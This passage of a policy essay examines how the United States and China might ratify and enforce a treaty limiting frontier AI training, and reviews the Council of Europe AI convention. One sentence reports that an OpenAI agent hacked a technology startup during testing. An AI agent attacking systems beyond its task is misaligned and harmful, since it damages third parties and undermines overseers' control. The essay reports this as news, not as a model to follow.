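Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, objected in 1995 that letting a bare majority of Congress approve such agreements makes the Treaty Clause almost redundant. He argued that the Constitution sets out one procedure for making treaties and deliberately makes it difficult. The drafters would have had little reason to require two-thirds of the Senate if a bare majority were enough.

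Those who accept congressional-executive agreements as a substitute for treaties argue that the Constitution gives both houses of Congress power over foreign commerce, and that a treaty on tariffs would bypass the House. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, wrote in 2017 that the question was "long ago settled" in favour of interchangeability, in a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes. Hathaway's *The Death of Article II Treaties* calls the two forms interchangeable "or at least nearly so" when Congress approves the agreement after negotiation. But agreements approved this way are even rarer than treaties, and the precedents come mostly from trade.

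Courts are unlikely to decide whether an agreement needs Senate approval as a treaty. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) argued that it was void without that approval, a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2001 as a political question.

The case for using legislation to limit AI training seems strong. Congress could almost certainly impose such a limit on American companies as a regulation of commerce, without any foreign agreement. It could probably also pass the same rule and authorise the president to promise it to China. Arms control offers some precedent. Under a 1961 statute, the executive may not commit the United States to militarily significant limits on its forces or weapons except by treaty or with further legislation, and Congress approved a 1972 interim agreement on Soviet and American missiles by joint resolution. If an AI agreement covered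 military systems, the 1961 statute would allow Congress to approve it by legislation but would rule out a purely presidential agreement.

The remaining obstacle is political. Some senators would regard a majority vote on a major security agreement as an attack on the Senate's role, and might vote against the agreement for that reason alone. Republican senators have already introduced a bill that would require the Senate's advice and consent before the United States joined or rejoined any international climate agreement. AIP's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026) lists 23 Republican co-sponsors and no Democrats.

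### What a president can agree to alone

A sole executive agreement needs no vote in Congress, but the president's own powers have to cover its subject. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt recognised the Soviet government and took over its claims to assets in the United States. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Belmont* (1937) that the arrangement did not require the Senate's participation.

Regulating an industry is much harder to justify this way, because the Constitution gives Congress the power over commerce. In 1953 a federal appeals court invalidated an executive agreement meant to keep foreign potatoes out of the American food market, reasoning that the president has no power of his own to regulate foreign commerce. The Congressional Research Service cautions that the court may not have needed this reasoning, since the executive had also failed to follow a procedure set by Congress.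 Still, limits on what a company may do in an American data centre are even further from the president's diplomatic powers than limits on imports.

Recent presidents have used an intermediate route, making agreements that they say existing statutes already allow. The Congressional Research Service calls such trade agreements "hybrid" and cites the 2023 agreement with Japan on critical minerals as an example. The best-known case outside trade is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. It is binding under international law, but the emissions targets that countries set under it are not. Obama expected Congress to refuse approval, so he joined without asking and planned to carry out the agreement under the Clean Air Act.

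President Obama chose to join the Paris climate agreement without a vote in Congress, so his negotiators had to keep American commitments within powers the executive already held. The talks nearly collapsed in their last hours because the final draft had "shall" where the Americans needed "should". A president can avoid a vote on an AI agreement in the same way, but only if the United States promises nothing that requires a new law.

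The president can also make a nonbinding political commitment. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) argues that these commitments increasingly overshadow treaties and executive agreements, including for some of the most consequential deals. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment, although people often call it an executive agreement. The Obama administration could keep its side by easing sanctions under powers Congress had already delegated. Trump abandoned the deal in 2018.

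A political commitment can also involve companies. Around 1970, foreign steel producers wrote letters promising to limit their exports to the United States, on the understanding that the American government would not impose mandatory limits. In *Consumers Union v. Kissinger* (1974), an appeals court upheld the arrangement because nobody could legally enforce the promises. A dissenting judge argued that the letters were still meant to restrain trade, and that the executive had used them to get around Congress's procedures.

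A president could ask American AI developers to promise to limit training while the Chinese government got the same promise from Chinese developers. This would not need a vote in Congress, but any developer could withdraw its promise, and developers that agreed with each other to limit training might face antitrust claims.

Congress is at least told about most of these arrangements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the duty to report them comes from the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, which covered binding agreements that presidents had not submitted as treaties. Congress extended the Act to important non-binding instruments in 2022. But telling Congress about a deal is not the same as obtaining its consent, as the Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* points out.

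### Turning an international duty into a rule for companies

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is the leading case on non-self-executing treaties, which courts cannot enforce without a further law. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican national, to death for murder. The police had never told him that he could contact his consulate, though a treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to review his case and those of other Mexicans in the same position. President Bush then directed state courts to comply.

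The Supreme Court accepted that the United States had a duty under international law. But it held that the relevant treaties did not make the international ruling enforceable in American courts, and that the president could not change this with a memorandum. Congress had passed no law to implement the ruling, and Texas executed Medellín later that year.

The case depended largely on the wording of the UN Charter, in which each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The Supreme Court read this as a promise that the political branches would act later. Drafters of an AI treaty would naturally write that each party shall ensure its developers stay below the limit, and an American court would probably read this the same way. They could instead impose the duties directly on developers, but on the usual view a treaty cannot create crimes or spend public money without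 a statute. When the Senate consents to a treaty, it also often declares that the treaty is not self-executing.

A training limit in an Article II treaty would therefore need two approvals. The treaty would need the votes of 67 senators, and then both houses would have to pass a law that binds companies, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate. A single bill can both approve a congressional-executive agreement and bind companies. The treaty route therefore adds a harder vote for any duty that requires new legislation. This disadvantage is smaller where the government can already carry out the duty under existing law.

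### How far would existing statutes go?

The most promising existing statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending certain goods, software and technology abroad. In June 2026 the department applied the Act to two of the most capable AI models then available, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order, which required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country or any "foreign person", including those inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned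 of a way around Fable's safeguards, but considered the weakness minor. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Lutnick eased the order two weeks later. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of 26 June that let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again and recorded Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

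The executive branch took two frontier models off the market within hours and kept at least one of them from the general public for 18 days, without a vote or a published rule. It is unclear whether it had the legal power to do this. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds in the letter. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, although the order covered foreigners from every country.

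The larger difficulty is that using a model over the internet may not count as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who types a question into Fable never sees the model's source code or its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

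The government could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. This is unconvincing, according to the essay, because export rules exclude compiled software from the deemed-export definition even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is somewhat more sympathetic to the government. He calls the legal framework plausible and suggests that some dangerous answers, such as those that help with cyberattacks, might themselves be controlled technology. He agrees that the weights are the clearest fit, but a control on the weights alone would not affect ordinary users, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

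No court has resolved this. A customer called Legion sued in June but dropped the case after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had also challenged the order, asking whether the Commerce Department had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The head of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

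The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to fill this gap. The bill would extend export controls to remote use of American technology, but it has not become law. The Commerce Department nevertheless issued a rule on 15 November that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that the department has authority for the whole rule, partly because the department had earlier pressed Congress to pass the bill.

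Even on the government's broadest reading, export law covers only what foreigners receive, so it would not stop an American company from training a larger model in an American data centre for American customers. American customers lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, and a company that checked citizenship could have kept serving them. Barring foreign employees from working on model weights would badly slow many developers, but it would not limit anyone's training compute.

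Other statutes do not clearly fill the gap. The emergency powers law behind most American sanctions covers dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, and the Treasury has used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But it exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilisation, to order developers to report large training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on it.

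Under existing law, a president could share the government's test results with Beijing and restrict how federal agencies use AI. A president could also tighten or loosen chip exports, so an American negotiator can offer China looser controls without first asking Congress. Stopping developers from sending model weights abroad fits export law fairly well, and compulsory reporting of training runs might survive a legal challenge. But a general limit on training and compulsory inspections of private data centres would both need new legislation, and the inspections also raise constitutional questions.

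Some members of Congress seem to think that even an emergency AI shutdown needs legislation. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after an OpenAI agent hacked a technology startup during testing.

A president can sometimes get more from companies through pressure than the law allows. Anthropic made its promise about standards while its models were still under the order, and Mayer Brown notes that another developer limited a release to a small group of partners that same day at the government's request. The United States might keep a promise to China this way for a while, but the pressure would fail once a developer sued and won, and the Chinese government would have good reason to worry about that. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through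 a transparent process set out in statute.

### How easily can a later president leave?

The Constitution sets out how the United States makes treaties but not how it ends them. When President Carter gave notice to end the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, several members of Congress sued. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) without ruling on the president's power. Presidents have since left several treaties on their own authority, so in practice the main delay in leaving is the treaty's notice period. Congress tried to prevent this for NATO with a law passed in December 2023, which forbids the president to withdraw without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no court has tested it.

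The Congressional Research Service describes a dispute over whether the president alone may withdraw from trade agreements that Congress approved by statute, since Congress holds the power over foreign commerce. A president can end a sole executive agreement as easily as a predecessor made it, subject to any notice period, and can drop a political commitment at once. The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, which shows how unstable presidential approval can be.

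*Giving the Treaty a Purpose* finds that treaties last longer than executive agreements. Some of this difference may be a selection effect, since presidents have more reason to seek 67 Senate votes for an agreement that already has lasting support.

For frontier AI, the domestic law probably matters more than the form of the agreement. If Congress writes a training limit into a statute, the limit stays in force after a president leaves the agreement, and only Congress can repeal it. Legislators might not want a limit that lasts this way, because American companies could remain bound after China was free to train without limit. They could write the law to expire with the agreement, but then a president could end both by withdrawing.

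A limit that rested only on Commerce Department rules would be even easier to remove. In January 2025, the Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide licensing requirements for advanced chips and model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

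## Who has to approve an agreement in China?

China's legislature also votes on important treaties, but by then Communist Party leaders have normally decided whether China should join, and ministries have had several chances to object out of public view.

### From the first draft to ratification

The basic rules come from China's 1990 law on concluding treaties (*中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法*), which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes with an English translation. The State Council, China's cabinet, concludes treaties with other countries. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions, decides whether to ratify the important ones. The president then ratifies them in line with that decision.

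For any treaty in the name of the country or its government, a ministry drafts a Chinese text, which the State Council has to approve before negotiations begin. If the talks call for a major change, the revised draft has to go back to the State Council. Chinese negotiators therefore need new approval before they can sign a large concession, whereas an American president can sign first and seek votes afterwards. This probably makes the Chinese side slower to move, but the people who still have to approve a signed text should find fewer surprises in it.

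What happens after signature depends on the kind of agreement. The AI examples in this table are guesses at where each would fall.

| Kind of agreement | Who approves it after signature | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Political treaties; treaties on territory, or on judicial assistance and extradition; treaties that conflict with Chinese law; treaties whose parties agree to require ratification; others subject to ratification | Standing Committee | A limit on training compute |
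| Other agreements for which the State Council or the parties require approval | State Council | A joint programme for testing models |
| The rest | Nobody, though a ministry has to file or register the text | A hotline between two agencies |

The State Council added measures that took effect in January 2023. According to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022), the measures list ten kinds of treaty that must go to the Standing Committee, compared with six in the 1990 law. They also require government lawyers to review a text before anyone signs it.

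A limit on AI training would almost certainly go to the Standing Committee. The United States would want a clause requiring ratification, and that clause alone would be enough to require the Committee's approval. Negotiators who wanted a faster route could leave the clause out and keep the duties within existing Chinese law, and the State Council might then approve the agreement itself. The two countries can use different procedures. Under the 1990 law, a two-party agreement then enters into force once each side has completed its own procedure and notified the other.

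### The Party decides first

Under the 2023 measures, officials must also report a treaty to the Party's Central Committee before concluding it if it involves vital national interests in fields such as politics, the economy and security. The Central Committee has about 200 full members and usually meets once a year, so in practice these reports go to a small group of top Party leaders.

An agreement on frontier AI would surely qualify. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry, 2025) reports that a new State Council white paper extended China's arms control agenda to AI, outer space and cyberspace.

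Officials have to "report" such a treaty, and other rules make this nearly the same in practice as asking permission. *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (Xinhua, 2023) puts all foreign relations under the Party's leadership. Article 9 assigns foreign policy decisions to a "central leading body for foreign affairs", which *China's Foreign Relations Law* (Rudolf, 2023) identifies as the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. A draft revision of the law governing the State Council, *中华人民共和国国务院组织法(修订草案)* (NPC Observer, 2023), requires the State Council to carry out the Party leadership's decisions resolutely. Under these rules, the State Council could not realistically conclude a treaty that Party leaders had rejected. It would also have little reason to fear losing a vote in the Standing Committee, which works under the same leadership.

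The nearest Chinese equivalent of the 67th senator is Xi Jinping and the few people whose advice he takes on AI. China's win-set is therefore close to the range of agreements Xi would accept. That range could be wide, because he does not need votes from an opposing party. It could also change suddenly if he changed his view of AI or the United States.

### The agencies with a stake in AI

Xi still relies on others to explain the technology and to carry out whatever China promises. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 guide to the agencies on both sides, calls the Chinese system fragmented by design, since Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, oversees the internet regulator. Ding Xuexiang is responsible for science policy and economic planning, He Lifeng for trade talks with the United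 States, and Zhang Guoqing for industry.

Below them are the agencies themselves. Their possible objections to a training limit, in the last column, are inferences from what each one does.

| Body | Role in AI | Possible objection to a training limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Regulates algorithms and online content, and clears generative AI services for release | A new inspectorate might take over part of its work |
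| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | Slower growth in a favoured industry |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning and AI data centres | Less use for the data centres it has planned |
| Ministries of State Security and Public Security | Intelligence, policing and cybersecurity | Foreign inspectors at sensitive sites |
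| People's Liberation Army | Military uses of AI, including commercial advances it can adopt | Loss of capable models, and inspection of its computers |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represents China in AI talks | Probably few, but it cannot give orders to the others |

None of these bodies both specialises in evaluating frontier risk and has authority over the others. Some technical institutes can test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025. But they do not set national security policy. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which foreigners sometimes mistake for a government safety institute, is a network of existing organisations and does no testing of its own. The closest thing to an official list of frontier risks is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee issued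 with China's cybersecurity emergency centre in September 2025. It covers loss of control, as well as misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The American government has a similar problem, because its testing centre has expertise but cannot block a release.

Before Xi approves an agreement, somebody has to tell him whether a threshold of 10^27 FLOP would catch dangerous models or mainly hold back Chinese companies. There is no evaluator that everyone accepts, so economic planners and security officials can each give him a different answer, and the safest response to conflicting advice is often to wait.

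Agencies can also directly narrow the range of agreements China would accept, by getting exceptions written into the Chinese draft. Suppose the Ministry of State Security refuses to let foreign inspectors into data centres that serve the government, and the army wants its own computers exempt. Each request looks modest to Chinese officials, and the State Council grants both. American negotiators then receive a draft under which China could train a very large model in places inspectors may not enter. Although nobody in Beijing voted against the treaty, enough senators would reject these terms to block it.

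Xi could overrule both agencies, so their objections would matter most where he was undecided or had not looked at the details, such as those of inspection, where a training limit is most likely to fail. The Foreign Ministry could not overcome those objections alone because, as Asia Society notes, it lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the agencies that run AI policy. Its department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation at the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society says that channel collapsed after the change of government in Washington mainly because both sides had sent generalists.

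### Does China ratify what it signs?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is a good test of the common view that China can ratify whatever its leader signs. China took part in the negotiations throughout and was the second country to sign, after the United States, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

China began promising to ratify soon afterwards. In March 1999 President Jiang Zemin said the treaty would go to the legislature "very soon", according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. In September 2003 China's ambassador in Vienna promised to do the utmost to complete ratification "at an early date", according to Dawn's *China assures UN of ratifying CTBT soon*. About ten years after signing, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the government had sent the treaty to the Standing Committee.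 Several years later China was still promising to advance the deliberations. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) still lists China among the nine countries that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force.

China's leaders were probably waiting for the United States to ratify the treaty, which the US Senate rejected in October 1999. Two weeks after that vote, the Chinese arms control official Sha Zukang said that American approval would "facilitate" ratification in China, according to The Independent. An opinion article in China Daily (2014) blamed American behaviour for the legislature's hesitation and predicted that China would ratify if the United States did. The armed forces or members of the legislature may have resisted, but this is a less likely explanation. A legislature under Party leadership could hardly have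 held up the treaty for two decades if Party leaders wanted it.

The common view is probably right about what Chinese leaders can do, but a signature is weak evidence that they will ratify. They could likewise sign an AI treaty and leave it with the Standing Committee until the US Senate acted. The other well-known treaty that China has signed but not ratified is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which it signed in 1998.

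### Compliance with and without ratification

China says it has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1996, but in February 2026 the United States accused it of a secret test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) sets out the evidence. American officials cited a magnitude 2.75 event, recorded by a station in Kazakhstan, and called it a probable explosion. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, but they were far too weak for it to establish the cause with confidence.

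China denied the American accusation. Ambassador Li Song argued that the network's findings showed it to be groundless (*China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The findings neither disprove nor confirm the accusation, because the network could not determine what the events were. On-site inspectors might have settled the matter, but the treaty allows them only after it enters into force. Two governments that promised to respect an AI training limit while awaiting ratification could have the same kind of dispute over a suspicious pattern of electricity use instead of a tremor.

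Ratification would not remove every doubt about whether China would comply. The Foreign Relations Law commits China to fulfil its treaties in good faith, but Article 31 adds that carrying them out must not undermine sovereignty, national security or public interests. Rudolf calls this the law's most concerning provision, because the government can stretch such vague terms and their meaning may shift over time. It could easily apply them to an inspection of a data centre. Other states would cite the Vienna Convention, which bars states from using domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty, but this may have little effect. China ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996, but in 2016 it rejected the ruling of a tribunal set up under that convention, saying the tribunal had no jurisdiction.

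China has one clear advantage over the United States in carrying out an agreement. The leaders who approve a treaty can also tell regulators to impose its terms on companies, without needing 60 votes in a body like the US Senate. The Cyberspace Administration already requires developers of large language models to submit security assessments, so it would have existing rules to build on.

Companies and local governments may still not fully carry out Beijing's orders. Asia Society reports that technology firms have resisted early government efforts to inventory their data. Provinces and cities cannot conclude treaties without the central government's authorisation, but local officials would have to help enforce an agreement, and they benefit when a local AI company grows. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, some local governments under-reported emissions until Beijing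 sent its own inspectors.

On paper, leaving a treaty is harder for China than for the United States. The 1990 law requires China to follow the same steps to withdraw as to join, so the Standing Committee would have to approve leaving any treaty it ratified, whereas American presidents have left treaties on their own authority. This requirement is a weak barrier if the same Party leaders control both decisions. Continuity of leadership may do more to keep China in a treaty, since Xi faces no term limit and is less likely than an American president to be followed soon by a critic of the deal.

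### Judging Chinese approval from outside

Chinese diplomats can use speeches and past votes to estimate how many US senators are likely to support an agreement, but American diplomats have little comparable evidence about Beijing. They may not learn which agencies objected to a draft, or whether Xi has read it. Chinese law requires the Standing Committee to publish the treaties it ratifies, but the State Council sets the rules for publishing all others. Official policy papers help only a little. Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) found that the recent white paper gave only limited insight into the reasons for China's nuclear build-up.

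This secrecy can hurt China as well. A Chinese negotiator who says the army will never accept inspections may be telling the truth, but can't prove it the way an American can by pointing to 34 senators who oppose a treaty. The Americans may assume the claim is a bluff and hold out for terms that Beijing cannot approve. If China then failed to ratify, or ratified and did not comply, the Americans would struggle to tell whether Xi had changed his mind or could not get the agencies to cooperate. They would need to know which, because more time or a narrower text might rescue a deal that an agency had blocked but would only reward a leader who was stalling.

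Outsiders can see some signs of how broad the backing for an agreement is. A delegation that included security officials and people who test models would suggest broader backing than one made up only of diplomats. Asia Society is watching for Zeng Yi, who runs a state-backed AI safety institute in Beijing. A Chinese rule requiring developers to report their large training runs would be stronger evidence if it were issued before ratification, because the agencies would already have had to accept part of what the treaty required.

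## What does the first binding AI treaty show about ratification?

Governments have so far had to seek approval at home for only one binding treaty devoted to AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. They negotiated it at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU but counts all 27 EU countries among its 46 members. The convention covers issues including privacy, discrimination and people's ability to contest decisions made with AI. It does not limit the training of frontier models, so it should be much easier to approve than a treaty that did.

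### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The Council of Europe's ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024. Eleven non-members, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped draft it, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). China took no part. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and *Council of Europe, first artificial intelligence treaty drafted* (De La Feld, 2024) lists ten signatories from that day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU.

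The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories to the convention but only one ratification by 23 October 2026. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified it on 15 May, during a ministerial meeting in Chișinău. In September, the organisation's table still listed only the EU as having ratified, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).

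Under Article 30 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), five signatories must ratify, including at least three Council of Europe member states, and the convention enters into force three to four months later. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state, so the convention needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from members. Even if all four had arrived the day after the Dutch listing, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

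Some websites nevertheless report that the treaty is already in force. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that have ratified it. The United Kingdom and Norway have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and France has not signed it individually because the EU signed for its members.

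The pace is not unusual for this organisation. Its 2001 convention on cybercrime had the same ratification threshold and took 31 months from opening to entry into force. The AI convention would match that if it received the four ratifications it still needs by the end of December 2026. But if a limit on frontier training took 31 months to enter into force, developers would train several generations of models in the meantime.

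### How the EU approved it

The EU can join treaties in its own right. The European Commission negotiates on a mandate from the Council of the European Union, where the 27 governments vote. The Council decides whether to sign the treaty and later whether to ratify it, a step EU law calls "conclusion". For an agreement like this one, the European Parliament must consent before the Council ratifies. Parliament can approve or reject the text but not amend it.

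In August 2024, 24 EU governments voted for the EU to sign the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, and three abstained (Council of the European Union, *End of Written Procedure*, 2024). The abstentions could not block the decision because it needed only a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. The Commission proposed ratification on 3 June 2025 (European Commission, *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken*, 2025). Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). That is 72% of the members who took part, which would also meet the US Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties. The governments took the final decision on 21 April (Council of the European Union, *Council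 Decision (EU) 2026/1080*, 2026).

The EU ratified the convention 20 months after signing it, and nine of those months passed before the Commission proposed ratification. It took this long even though almost nobody in Europe stood to lose anything. A July 2025 draft, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025), provides that the EU will carry out the convention exclusively through its AI Act and other EU law, so the convention gave European companies no new duties.

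The same draft argues that the convention overlaps so much with EU rules that the EU has exclusive power to conclude it, and that "only the Union should become a party". This spared the EU from needing 27 national ratifications, but it also made entry into force harder. The convention needs three Council of Europe member states to ratify it, and those now have to come from the 19 of 46 members that are outside the EU. Fifteen of the 19 have signed, including the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Andorra and San Marino.

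Portugal disputed the legal argument when the Council voted on signature. It pointed out that the convention does not completely exclude national security, which is the member states' responsibility, because security activities must still respect international law. France was more worried about influence in the conference of the parties, which will interpret the text and consider amendments once the convention is in force. The EU wants 27 votes there. If it fails to get them, the Commission should, under the draft, propose letting member states join separately, and France warned that it would insist on that proposal.

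If the first parties were the EU and four others, the EU would have 27 of 31 votes. But the parties have to adopt the conference's rules by consensus, so any one of the four could block them. A government might ratify early to have a say over those rules, or stay out because it expects to be outvoted.

A treaty on frontier AI might not be ratified so simply. When a treaty covers matters that remain with the member states, the EU and its members usually join it together, in what lawyers call a mixed agreement. Each country then ratifies under its own constitution, which in Belgium can involve regional parliaments. In 2016 the parliament of Wallonia briefly held up the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada. The draft decision says the division of powers must be assessed afresh for any future AI agreement. An agreement that sent inspectors into government data centres would touch national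 security, so it would probably be mixed.

### The British, Japanese and Canadian routes

None of these three countries had ratified by late October 2026, though none of them requires a two-thirds vote.

| Country | How approval works | Can the legislature stop ratification? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Ministers lay the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days and may ratify if neither house objects | The House of Commons can, by objecting repeatedly, since each objection starts another 21 days. The House of Lords can only make ministers explain themselves |
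| Japan | The cabinet needs the approval of the Diet, the parliament, for treaties that require new laws or spending or are politically important | Yes, but the lower house prevails if the upper house disagrees or does not act within 30 days |
| Canada | The cabinet decides. Since 2008 its policy has been to put treaties before the House of Commons for 21 sitting days first | Not directly, but the federal parliament or the provinces may have to pass laws to carry the treaty out |

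Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention* confirms that the British government would lay the text before Parliament before ratifying it. Parliament does not have to vote. The government could normally finish this stage within a few months if it wanted to ratify, so the delay since September 2024 probably reflects its priorities more than resistance in Parliament. Much the same is true in Canada, and in Japan whenever the cabinet has a majority in the lower house.

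Even with these short procedures, ratification can take a long time because governments usually change domestic law first. After North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its next steps were a legal analysis and work to align national law (Meta.mk, 2026). Canada faces a further problem because its provinces control some of the subjects involved. Article 33 lets a federal state take on only the duties that fit its division of powers, and this is the only reservation the convention permits.

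### What happened to the American signature?

The Biden administration signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature. The Trump administration has not ratified it, but the Dutch Treaty Database still listed the United States as a signatory in October 2026. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based on seven interviews with negotiators and observers, calls ratification under Trump highly unlikely.

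Leaving the signature in place barely constrains the administration. A signatory has an interim duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose, but this treaty's text is so general that the duty rules out few AI policies. A later president could act on the signature without new negotiations.

### The choice over private companies

Article 3 treats governments and companies differently. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system for a ministry. For all other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it may change its declaration at any time.

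The EU declared that it will use the AI Act to apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU. Norway also chose to apply them to companies, but didn't name a law. Ukraine declared that it would take other appropriate measures, without saying what they are. A Ukrainian ministry that screens benefit claims with AI would therefore have to meet the convention's standards on transparency and remedies, while a Ukrainian bank that screens loan applications with AI would have to meet whatever standards Ukraine considers appropriate.

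The gap may be smaller in practice than in the declarations. The EU's stronger wording refers back to a law that already applied, and Ukraine, as a candidate for EU membership, will probably adopt similar rules anyway.

The first public drafts covered companies directly, but a July 2023 draft did not. According to Hoxtell, American negotiators said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and President Biden's 2023 executive order applied largely to federal agencies. The negotiators could accept covering government contractors because the executive already had legal authority over them. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the Americans. The Commission wanted the convention to cover companies by default but allow parties to exempt them.

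Hoxtell is right that the American model prevailed, but goes too far in at times describing private companies as excluded from the treaty. Even a party that picks "other appropriate measures" must address risks from private actors, and the Commission also won the compulsory declaration. However, the convention sets no standard for judging whether those measures are good enough.

The result fits the argument that a negotiator whose options are limited at home gets better terms. American officials could not promise to regulate companies without Congress. The Europeans could accept almost any text, because their own law would bind companies in Europe regardless, and many EU governments, including Germany and France, cared more about wide participation than about ambitious terms. The Europeans' concession secured an American signature, but the United States has not ratified the treaty. Canada,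 Japan and the United Kingdom got the flexibility they wanted and have not ratified it either.

Companies hardly fought over the convention. Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part in the talks, but company attendance at the plenary meetings fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. American firms expected no new rules from the treaty, and European firms would have to comply with the AI Act in any case.

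Civil society groups objected strongly to leaving companies out of the treaty. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, warned that doing so would send a "dangerous signal" and could reduce the treaty to symbolic law. Other critics argued that most of the risks to human rights come from how companies design and use AI. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI* calls the result a "get-out clause" for the private sector. These critics had little chance to change the wording because governments had shut non-governmental participants out of the drafting group.

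### The exemption for national security

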